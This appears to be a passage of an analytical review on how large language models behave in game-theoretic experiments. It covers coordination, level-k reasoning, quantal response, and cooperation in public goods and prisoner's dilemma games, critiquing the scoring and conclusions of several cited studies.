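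Researchers could test this link in language models by asking a model, in separate requests, how right or wrong each action is under each description, then using the ratings to predict its moves. If moral judgment explains GPT-4o's choices in MoralSim, the model should rate using the harmful cleaner as worse than breaking the contract when the other side is already doing the same. If it rated them equally but still chose the safe cleaner far more often than it honoured the contract, moral judgment would not explain the difference, and researchers would need another way to predict how the description affects utility.

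## Predicting the other player and acting on the prediction

In most games, unlike a single prisoner's dilemma, the best move depends on what the other player does. A player then has to predict the other's move and choose the best reply to that prediction, and can fail at either step.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that can help tell these failures apart. The experiment tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. All five date from 2023 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the results don't show how current models play.

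### Six families of games

The models played 144 games in which two players have two options each. They played ten rounds at a time, against one another and against copies of themselves. The prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the history, and called the options J and F. The model answered with one letter at temperature zero. The table shows GPT-4's points as a share of what it would have earned with the highest payoff in every round.

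| Family | What the games have in common | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Both players can get their best result together | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both gain by defecting and lose if both do | 0.871 |
| Unfair | One player can always come out ahead | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium | 0.806 |
| Biased | Both want to match, but on different options | 0.798 |
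| Second best | Both do better by settling for their second-best result | 0.763 |

All five models did best in the win-win games and worst in the second-best games. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models are good at self-interested games and poor at coordination. The scores are weak evidence for this conclusion, because both players can score 1 in a win-win game but not in a biased one.

The high score in the prisoner's dilemma family is also weak evidence of forecasting ability. In one test, a scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. This earned the most points, since the script ignored GPT-4's moves, but it also looks unforgiving. When the researchers described the script in advance, GPT-4 defected from the start. When they said instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went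 back to cooperating.

### The Battle of the Sexes

The researchers then looked closely at one biased game. In the traditional story, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. The first number in each cell is the football lover's payoff and the second is the ballet lover's.

| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
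| Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Going to the same event is a Nash equilibrium, whichever event it is, so the theory doesn't determine which one the couple will choose. There is also an equilibrium in which each picks their own favourite with probability 10/17, and they meet less than half the time. Over ten rounds, the main possibilities compare as follows.

| What the players do | Football lover | Ballet lover |
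|---|---|---|
| Both insist on their own favourite | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose at random, as in the third equilibrium | 41 | 41 |
| Both always choose football | 100 | 70 |
| Both take turns | 85 | 85 |
| One insists on football, the other alternates | 50 | 35 |

Taking turns wastes no rounds and gives both players the same total. It is also stable, even with a known last round, because a player who breaks the pattern gets 0 in that round instead of 7 or 10. Getting started without an agreement is difficult. People often manage it, but not automatically. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment with a related game in which the players have to choose different options. Turn-taking emerged more often when people could watch each other moving towards an option before committing.

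### A partner who takes turns

Akata and colleagues wrote a script that alternated between the two options, starting with the one its partner preferred. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched the script in five and earned 50 of a possible 85 points. It did the same when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options, the units and the story. None of the other four models matched the script in more than six rounds.

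Insisting can make sense if it might persuade the partner to give in. GPT-4 loses 7 points each time it refuses on the partner's turn, but if the partner then gave in for good, it would gain 3 extra points on each of the partner's later turns. In round 2, it would lose 7 points to gain 12. By round 6, the partner has only two turns left after the current one, so GPT-4 would lose 7 points to gain at most 6, but it still refused in rounds 6, 8 and 10.

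GPT-4 could forecast the script's moves by then. In a separate run, the researchers asked it for a prediction before each round, and it was right from round 5 onwards. When they presented the game as one between two other players, it was right from round 3. Even a correct forecast may be too uncertain to justify choosing ballet, which has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is at least 59% likely to choose it too. But a player who has recognised a strict alternation should be more than 59% sure.

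Akata and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 understood the other player's pattern but didn't act on it. The experiment shows only that GPT-4 could predict correctly when asked. In the ordinary game it had to answer with a single letter, so it may not have formed a prediction before choosing.

GPT-4 played better when it was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. It began to alternate from round 5, matched the alternating script in eight rounds and would have earned 71 points. In the published results for games with the players' roles reversed, however, the version that predicted first matched the script in only 30% of rounds, compared with 50% for ordinary GPT-4. A player who expects an alternating partner to repeat its last move will fail to match it every time, so acting on a poor forecast can be worse than always insisting on the same option.

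In the same study, 195 people played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing whether their partner was human. Some played against ordinary GPT-4 and others against the version that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored more with the predicting version and matched its choice more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly but people's scores didn't change noticeably. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human. No pairs of people played each other, so the study can't show whether GPT-4 was a worse partner than a person would have been.

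Reasoning before a move doesn't always help. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), four Llama and Qwen models almost always coordinated when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, the second player began to push for the option it preferred, and coordination got worse. General reasoning may focus a model on its own payoffs, whereas asking it for a prediction focuses it on its partner.

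### Limited reasoning and noisy choice

Level-k reasoning is one of two standard ways economists describe players who fall short of the ideal. It limits how many steps of reasoning a player takes. A level-0 player ignores the other player, for example by choosing at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

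In the Battle of the Sexes, the football lover averages 5 points against a random partner by choosing football and 3.5 by choosing ballet, so a level-1 player insists on its own favorite. A level-2 player expects its partner to insist and gives way, while a level-3 player expects its partner to give way and insists. Two players at the same level, from level 1 upwards, therefore always choose different events.

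Quantal response adds noise to the reply. If U(a) is the payoff a player expects from option a, the player chooses a with probability

P(a) = e^(ηU(a)) / Σ e^(ηU(b)),

where the sum runs over all options b. The precision η measures how strongly payoffs affect the choice, so multiplying every payoff has the same effect as raising η. At η = 0 the choice is random, and as η grows it approaches the best reply.

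Suppose η is 0.5 and the football lover is certain that the partner will choose ballet. Ballet is worth 7 and football 0, so the player chooses ballet 97% of the time. If the player thinks the partner is only 60% likely to choose ballet, ballet is worth 4.2 and football 4, and the player chooses ballet 52% of the time. Mistakes become rarer as the payoff they would lose grows. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's forecast also has to match the other's actual noisy behaviour.

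Noise of this kind doesn't explain GPT-4's play against the alternating script. If it expected ballet in rounds 6, 8 and 10, any positive η would make ballet its more likely choice in those rounds, but it chose football every time. Level 1 fits the moves better, but a level-1 player expects its partner to choose at random, which isn't what GPT-4 predicted when asked.

### Games that reveal a player's level

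Players at levels 1, 3 and 5 all insist in the Battle of the Sexes, so insisting doesn't reveal a player's level. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that many games used to measure levels have this flaw. They built four games in which each level up to 9 or 10 has its own move.

In one game, each player picks a whole number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the other's gets 24 more, and one whose number is 1 below gets 8 more. A level-0 player takes 70, a level-1 player replies with 68, a level-2 player with 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

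In some trials, Zhang and Sarkar told the models how deeply the opponent reasoned. In others, the models had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often each model gave the exact answer the researchers counted as correct.

| Model | Number game, told the level | Number game, from past moves | Five-player ring, from past moves | All-pay auction, from past moves | Demand game, from past moves |
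|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 81% | 61% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91% | 91% | 64% | 10% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 90% | 66% | 14% | 3% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90% | 81% | 55% | 18% | 1% |

When the prompt said how many levels deep to reason, three of the four models usually went to exactly that level. Sonnet was within one level 99% of the time in the number game, but it tended to stop one step short, though the individual replies it worked out were correct. These models could therefore reason many levels deep when told how deep to go.

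The way replies are scored probably explains at least part of the drop in some games, where models seem to almost lose the ability to infer an opponent's level from past moves. In the demand game, each player claims up to 20 points. If the claims total no more than 20, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, the player with the lower claim gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent claims 19, and Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the correct reply.

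However, they generated the past moves with the quantal response formula. Even at the highest precision they used, which produced the results in the table, that opponent would claim 19 only about 41% of the time and would often claim less. Against this opponent, claiming 18 earns 5.9 points on average and claiming 15 earns 10.5, so a model that replied well to the moves it saw would have been marked wrong.

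In the number game, the models identified an opponent at the deepest level, level 9, almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they chose 70 instead of the expected 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 move. By their formula, however, the opponent chooses 52 only about 76% of the time, so choosing 50 earns about 68 points on average, which is less than the certain 70 points from choosing 70. To judge whether a player acts on its forecast, a researcher therefore needs to know both which move the player thinks most likely and how sure it is.

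### Qwen models as static players

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) argues that a model learns in training to associate a level with a type of game and keeps that level in every round, rather than working its way up the levels. Teo, an independent researcher, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, temperature, wording and other settings.

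In the first game, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player guesses 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2 and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. People in the original experiment averaged about 37.

Teo reports that larger models guessed lower, as if they reasoned more deeply, but two of the six sizes don't fit this pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That is less than one step of reasoning from a starting point of 50, but it could also be two steps from 100, since it is two thirds of two thirds of 100. The model's estimated depth of reasoning therefore depends on which starting point the researcher assumes.

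The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 44.5 when Teo stored each parameter with 8 bits and about 0.9 with 4 bits. If a guess of 50 is level 0, the first guess is below level 1 and the second is close to level 10. Compressing the parameters shouldn't change how the model understands the game, but it raised the model's apparent level by nearly ten.

The second game was a ten-round public goods game for four players. Each had 20 tokens per round, and every token a player contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four. People contribute about half their tokens at first, then about 0.9 fewer each round. Contributions by Qwen models of every size stayed flat or rose slightly, which Teo takes as evidence that the models don't revise their beliefs during the game.

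Flat contributions are weak evidence for this because each group consisted of copies of one model with the same settings. If all four copies contribute about the same amount from the start, they have little reason to change their contributions. The models did respond when Teo told them what the others would contribute. For each extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model added between 0.47 and 0.70, which is close to what people do. Scripted partners who suddenly stopped contributing would be a better test.

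Teo treats this response as the public goods game's counterpart of reasoning depth. But in a single round, a player who wants tokens should contribute nothing, whatever the others do, because each token contributed returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Players at every level from 1 up therefore make the same choice. Matching the others' contributions indicates willingness to reciprocate, so the two games can't be used to test whether a model reasons at the same level in both.

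The results on how the game ends support Teo's account better. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it had a fixed length. The theory allows for this difference, since 80% is above the one-half threshold for sustaining full contributions. But even when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature but one. It seems to have responded to the type of game rather than to how many rounds were left. Because Teo tried only one continuation probability, the results don't show whether the model would have reacted to the threshold itself.

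### An account of how models differ from people

In an earlier paper, Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a general explanation of why models and people play differently. It uses two equations:

person's choice = theoretical choice + correction

model's choice = theoretical choice

The correction represents the effects of limited thinking on human decisions, such as relying on habits, reference points or what others are doing. Teo argues that a language model avoids these limits in familiar games because the solutions were in its training data. In unfamiliar games it would have to work out the answer, and its errors should differ from human ones.

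The paper reports no new experiment and fits no model to data. Its evidence is a table of earlier studies, compiled largely from their abstracts, which seldom report how big the differences were. Some entries don't match the equations. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people, although defection is among the best-known solutions in game theory. GPT-4's insistence in the Battle of the Sexes doesn't match the equations either.

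In Teo's later experiment, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still contributed about 8 of its 20 tokens in the last round, even with neutral wording, although the theoretical choice is zero. Where equilibrium seems implausible, Teo allows the theoretical choice to come from level-k reasoning or quantal response instead. That could make the equations fit the results, but only by giving up the prediction that models play the textbook solution.

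The account makes testable claims. Teo predicts that people will depart from theory by at least half a standard deviation more when they face a named opponent than when they see only a group's total, and that models won't show this difference. A second proposed test describes the same game in at least five ways. Human deviations should stay much the same across the descriptions, while a model that is recalling solutions should be sensitive to the wording.

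### Whether a fitted number carries over

A researcher can almost always find a level or a precision that fits a set of moves reasonably well. The number is a prediction only if it also fits moves that weren't used to estimate it, preferably in another game. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) combines the two approaches by making precision proportional to a player's level, with a scaling factor for the context. If researchers refit that factor for each game, it can absorb the differences that a prediction should explain.

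Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, fitted quantal response to language models' choices in two games. In a bluffing game, each player had a secret number from 1 to 6, claimed to have that number or a higher one, and could challenge the other's claim. The fitted precision ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fitted precision was practically zero for every model with usable data.

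A precision of zero means choosing at random, but the models cooperated in roughly nine out of ten moves. The fitted precision was zero because the payoff formula used in the fit favours defection in most rounds. Quantal response can't give the less profitable option a higher probability, so the closest it could get to steady cooperation was an even split. Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the formula for the bluffing game didn't match that game's real payoffs either.

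They also checked how well different rules predicted choices left out of the fitting. A fixed bluffing rate for each model, based on how often it had bluffed before and not on payoffs, predicted those choices at least as well as every equilibrium and every version of quantal response they tried.

Researchers can fit a precision even to moves that a model didn't choose. In the first version of the study, a limit on answer length left many of Kimi K2's replies empty, and the software recorded each empty reply in the prisoner's dilemma as a defection. The researchers fitted a precision of 1.10 to those moves and later withdrew it. Sampling settings also affect the estimate. In a different decision task, *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) reports a fitted precision close to infinity at a temperature of 0, 13.25 at 0.5, and 8.93 at 1.

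The rate of bluffing with a low number also changed over time. Across all the models, it varied between 48% and 64% over ten rounds, although the fit treated every round as a separate game. The wording of the game's description had a much larger effect on some models. GPT-4o mini bluffed with a low number 8% of the time under the original description and 65% to 67% of the time under two others, so even its simple bluffing rate would have to be measured again whenever the wording changed. Claude Haiku's rate was about 59% under all three descriptions.

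## Whether newer and reasoning models play closer to theory

Companies have replaced most of the models in these experiments with ones that solve harder problems in mathematics and programming. If the mismatches with theory were reasoning errors, they should shrink as models improve. Some evidence suggests that they do. GPT-4 never adjusted to a partner who took turns, while three of the four 2026 models in the level-k experiment could usually reason exactly as many steps ahead as the prompt asked.

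But the expectation assumes both that newer models are better at working out which move earns them the most points, given what the others will do, and that they are trying to earn points for themselves. The public goods game shows why an experiment can support one of these claims without the other.

### What a selfish player gives

In a public goods game, each of N players receives e tokens and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by α, a number larger than 1 but smaller than N, and divides the result equally. A player who contributes c tokens, in a group that contributes C tokens altogether, ends up with

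e − c + αC/N.

With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player. The giver loses 0.6, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. A selfish player therefore gives nothing in a single round, whatever the others do. If each player starts with 20 tokens, the main outcomes are as follows.

| What the players do | Tokens for each |
|---|---|
| All four give everything | 32 |
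| Nobody gives anything | 20 |
| Three give everything, one gives nothing | 24 for each giver, 44 for the free-rider |

If the game repeats and everyone stops contributing after the first defection, full contributions can last when the chance of another round is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 1/2.

A player might also care about the others, valuing each token they receive at half a token of its own. For each token it contributes, this player loses 0.6 tokens and the others gain 1.2 in total, which it values at 0.6, so it is indifferent between contributing and keeping the token. If it cared about the others any more than that, its best choice would be to contribute all 20 tokens. Better calculation should therefore push a selfish player's contribution towards zero and a generous player's towards 20. A low contribution is a sign of good reasoning only if we already know that the player wants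 tokens for itself.

### Reasoning models that gave less

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared such models with ordinary ones in a seven-player public goods game. The game lasted 15 rounds, with 20 tokens per player in each round and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven players share one fund, a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its giver.

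In each round, the players first chose between two groups with separate funds. In one group, members could use a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the player being punished. The prompt described the rules and the recent history but set no goal, and the players couldn't send messages.

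Punishment can give even a selfish player a reason to contribute. With all seven players in the group, a player gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping 20 instead of contributing them. If each of the other six then spends one token on punishing that player, the player loses 18. However, a selfish player would prefer to leave the punishing to others and keep its own token.

The table shows the average results. A free-rider here is a player who gives 5 tokens or fewer.

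| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Free-riders | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
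| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary model. Groups of reasoning models also earned less on average, about 41 tokens per player per round compared with 45.5 for groups of ordinary models. People in the experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3 tokens.

The three o3-mini rows, by contrast, show contributions rising with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6, while earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0. They are the only rows that vary the amount of reasoning within one model. Without punishment, a player would average 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. (The 40 includes the second allowance, which the paper describes as reserved for the group with sanctions, but the published earnings add up only if everyone received it.) Rewards only move tokens between players, while each token spent on punishment destroys four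 in total, so any shortfall from that average is due to punishment. The shortfall is about 2 tokens per player per round at low effort and more than 10 at high effort. The high-effort groups would have earned more, 40 tokens each, if nobody had contributed or punished.

The title's claim that reasoning corrupts therefore rests on comparisons between models that also differ in size, training and developer. Since the prompt didn't specify a goal, low contributions could reflect a more selfish aim, better calculation, or both. The experiment can show how models behave when they have to infer an aim from the rules, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

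*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) also linked reasoning to less cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers as evidence that training for reasoning leads models to free-ride, but its own tests of newer models don't show the same divide between reasoning models and others.

### Newer models with reasoning switched off

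Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small model Qwen3 30B, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The models played four social dilemmas, each for a single round: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

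The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on text from reasoning models, which would make non-reasoning models behave more like reasoning models.

A difference in the prompts may matter as much. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma played once is the right answer given that goal, so the result shows that the newer models can find it. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was dominant and still chose at random to be unpredictable, which is a mistake in a game where being predictable does no harm. The results don't show what the models would have done without the instruction to maximise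 their own points.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning because it tests each of two models with its reasoning mode on and off. The sample prompt in the paper lists the payoffs but sets no goal. Reasoning raised both models' scores in games that require thinking several steps ahead, but it barely changed how often they cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time.

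### Twenty-five models and 38 games

These pairs come from a study published in April 2026 that compared 25 models from seven developers. The models made 826,990 decisions in 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games, coordination games and ten games about cooperation. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors.

Affonso concludes that models have converged in competitive and coordination games but not in cooperation. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. Competitiveness scores all fell between 0.28 and 0.38. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which works out to a coefficient of variation of about 0.5 across the models.

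A low coefficient shows that the models resemble one another, which they would also do if they all made the same mistakes. The scores also measure closeness to theory imperfectly. The coordination score counts how often two players' choices match, but it includes matching pennies, where one player wants a match, the other doesn't, and ideal players match only half the time. Affonso also gives the wrong solution for one of the five strategic depth games. In that game the lower of two requests wins, and Affonso gives 15 as the equilibrium request, but a player facing a request of 15 would do better by asking for 14.

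The cooperation score has a similar problem. In the harshest version of the prisoner's dilemma, T is 7 and R is 3, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 that each player gets if both always cooperate. Still, small flaws in the scoring can't explain a difference of 70 percentage points.

The table follows several product lines from older to newer models.

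| Product line | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI mini | GPT-4o mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 mini 38.5%, GPT-5 mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI nano | GPT-4.1 nano 15.1%, GPT-5 nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI full-size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
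| Anthropic Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Cooperation does not fall from one generation to the next in every model line, as it should if it were an error that models outgrow. It falls among OpenAI's small models but rises almost sevenfold among Google's Flash models. Affonso reports both shifts as very large, with effect sizes (Cohen's h) of 1.32 and 1.13, where 0.8 counts as large. The biggest OpenAI figure overstates the trend because it compares GPT-4o mini with the smaller GPT-5 nano. The larger models don't continue either company's trend, since GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

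Not all models faced the same opponents. The 16 mostly small and cheap models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each pairing. The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once each. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after cooperation and 5.1% after defection. If its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. The difference in opponents may therefore explain up to 14 points of the 32-point gap in cooperation between the two models, although a more cooperative player also draws more cooperation from a partner like tit-for-tat.

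The two models at the extremes still differ widely after this correction. GPT-5 nano cooperated 2.1% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 1.0% after its opponent defected, so no mix of opponents would have raised its rate much. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated.

Affonso also calls a model's developer the dominant predictor of how cooperative it is. The published rates support this only modestly. About 40% of the variation is between companies, but that share would average about 25% even if the 25 models were assigned to the seven companies at random. Anthropic's high rates account for most of the difference, and four of its six models faced only the fixed strategies.

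Changing the set-up can also affect play more than switching to a newer generation of model. In these games, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 22.2% of the time after a defection. When Pal and colleagues asked the same model about single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 99 of 100 answers after the other player had cooperated.

### The last round again

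Most of Affonso's cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts said so in advance, so the tenth round tests whether a model accounts for the fact that nobody can retaliate any more. Only GPT-5 did so in the experiment by Pal and colleagues. The table gives end-of-game cooperation rates for some of Affonso's models.

| Model | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |
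| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. The Gemini models and GPT-4.1 behave like the rational players Kreps and colleagues describe, cooperating while their reputation benefits them and defecting when it no longer does. To do this, a model has to recognise the last round and prefer its own points, so the experiment is evidence that these models do both.

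Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 treated the tenth round much like the ninth. Their cooperation rates are averages over very different opponents. Both models nearly always returned cooperation and rarely forgave a defection, so a rate near 57% probably means that they kept cooperating with partners who had cooperated and kept defecting against the others. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their explanations mentioned fairness even at the end. But Affonso accepts that they may just not have applied backward induction. Last-round cooperation is consistent with both interpretations.

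The newer Sonnet 4.6 was almost twice as likely as Sonnet 4.5 to cooperate in the last round. Later training moved the Sonnet models away from the prediction that selfish players won't cooperate in that round.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Theory predicts that selfish players will cooperate when the rules make cooperation worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues tested this by adding four mechanisms to their single-round games. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 points for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

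In a repeated game, players can punish each other's defection in later rounds. Tewolde and colleagues told the models that there was an 80% chance of another round and showed them the last three rounds. Under grim trigger, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma needs a chance of at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 50%. The trust game has the highest threshold. The partner gets 20 points for keeping the returns, 10 for sharing them and 4 once trust has broken down, so the threshold is (20 − 10)/(20 − 4), or 62.5%. An 80% chance is therefore enough to sustain cooperation in every game.

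With reputation, a player meets a new partner each round instead of keeping the same one, and each new partner can see what the player did before. Defecting on one partner may then lead later partners to defect in return. But punishing a defector also goes on the player's record as a defection, and a later partner can tell punishment from exploitation only by checking what the player's opponent had done before. One version of the experiment therefore showed only the new partner's own recent rounds, while another added the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.

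A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players can read. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting independently earns 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting independently. This works like the programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves, except that the players read a shared plan instead of each other's code.

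Contracts let the players agree on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose each player agrees to pay the other 2 points whenever it defects. A player who defects on a cooperator then gets 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1, but a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperation is then the dominant choice, as it would be with any payment above 1 point.

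The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and they then decided whether to use the winner. The table shows average earnings across all combinations of models, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
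|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

The models responded strongly to most of the mechanisms, as selfish but competent players would. Tewolde and colleagues prove that universal cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, but universal defection remains one too, so the differences between mechanisms don't contradict the theory.

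The ranking makes sense if the models find it hard to predict each other. Under a good contract, a player should cooperate whatever it expects the others to do, while under repetition it has to believe that they will reward cooperation. In the trust game, repetition did better than contracts, but this fits the explanation because the models had trouble writing good contracts for that game. Claude's proposals made cooperation the better choice 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

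### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

Repetition recovered 59% of the possible gain when partners stayed the same, but reputation recovered only 32% or 23% when partners changed. Reputation requires more of the players, because someone who was not involved has to punish a defector and everyone has to judge past disputes the same way. In a three-player game, one defector can also leave every player with a record of a failed round.

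Apart from the two versions of Gemini, the models free-rode or undercut their partners in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record. Later, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which gives a player no reason to build a good reputation. They cited uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their explanations and almost never mentioned reciprocity.

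Cooperation fell when Tewolde and colleagues gave the models more information, even though it should have helped by separating punishers from free-riders. They suggest that the extra history may confuse the models, and a shorter record worked better in their prisoner's dilemma. Under reputation, cooperation was also higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what one would expect from theory. Under repetition, varying that chance between 70% and 90% made little difference. All these values are above the 50% threshold, so this doesn't test whether the models would stop cooperating below it.

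### Selection for points

Tewolde and colleagues also asked what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. They couldn't run these dynamics for reputation, because the reputation results come from whole groups with changing partners rather than from separate matches between models.

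Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o and other players that sometimes cooperated, and average earnings fell from 7% to 2% of the possible gain. With repetition, mediators or contracts, average earnings rose to at least 99%. Players that ignored a mediator or stopped cooperating in a repeated game earned less once most of their opponents used these mechanisms well.

Earnings rose during the simulation because the models that handled the mechanisms badly became rare, not because any model changed its behaviour. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 30B had the highest average earnings in the original mix, at 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. After selection, Qwen's earnings fell to 1.47 and Claude's rose to 1.15. The estimates for Claude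 are very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.62 before selection, because the researchers ran each combination of models only three times.

The simulation therefore shows which models do well against each other under these rules, but it can't show that competition would make a given model more selfish or more skilled. It also assumes that users choose a model by its score in these games.

### Telling skill from selfishness

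A model's cooperation under a good contract is weak evidence about its motives, because selfish and generous players should both cooperate. Failure to cooperate there is more informative, since it is a mistake for both kinds of player. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma played once is a mistake only for a selfish player.

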